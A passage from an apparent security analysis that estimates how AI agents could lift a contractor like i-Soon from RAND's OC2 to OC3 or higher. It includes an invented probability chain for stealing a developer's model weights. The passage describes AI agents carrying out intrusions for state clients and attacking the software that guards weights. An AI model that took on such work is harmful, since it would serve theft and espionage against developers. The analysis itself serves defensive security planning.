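AI could instead make weak contractors unnecessary. Much of what i-Soon sold was convenience for officials who couldn't use hacking tools themselves. If an AI agent can take an order in plain Chinese and do the work, a provincial office may stop paying a company to do it. The MSS and the police would then have the same abilities themselves, and the developer would be no safer.

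### Which class could i-Soon reach now?

With the open models available in 2026, a firm like i-Soon could probably run routine operations at the low end of OC3, up from OC2. A few competent hackers supervising AI agents could do much of the work of the ten professionals in RAND's description of OC3, provided they checked the results. SL2 was probably enough against most of what such a firm did when i-Soon relied on phishing pages, but it therefore would no longer be.

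With a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the firm would reach the top of OC3. Inside a network, it might work about as well as some OC4 teams, but the MSS would still have to supply the rest of an OC4 operation.

An invented example shows how much AI could change a weak firm's odds. Suppose that without AI the firm has a 30% chance of getting into a developer's network, a 20% chance of spreading through it, a 10% chance of reaching the weights and a 30% chance of getting them out unnoticed. Its overall chance of success is about 0.2%. If AI raises the first two figures to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 2%. If AI also raises the third to 50%, because it can attack the software that guards the weights, the overall chance is nearly 10%. This last increase matters most to a developer, and Zero Energy is an early sign that it may be possible.

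RAND also wrote its security levels with the attackers of 2024 in mind. If AI has made all OC3 attackers more capable since then, a developer could implement every measure on RAND's SL3 list and still be less secure than SL3 is meant to be.
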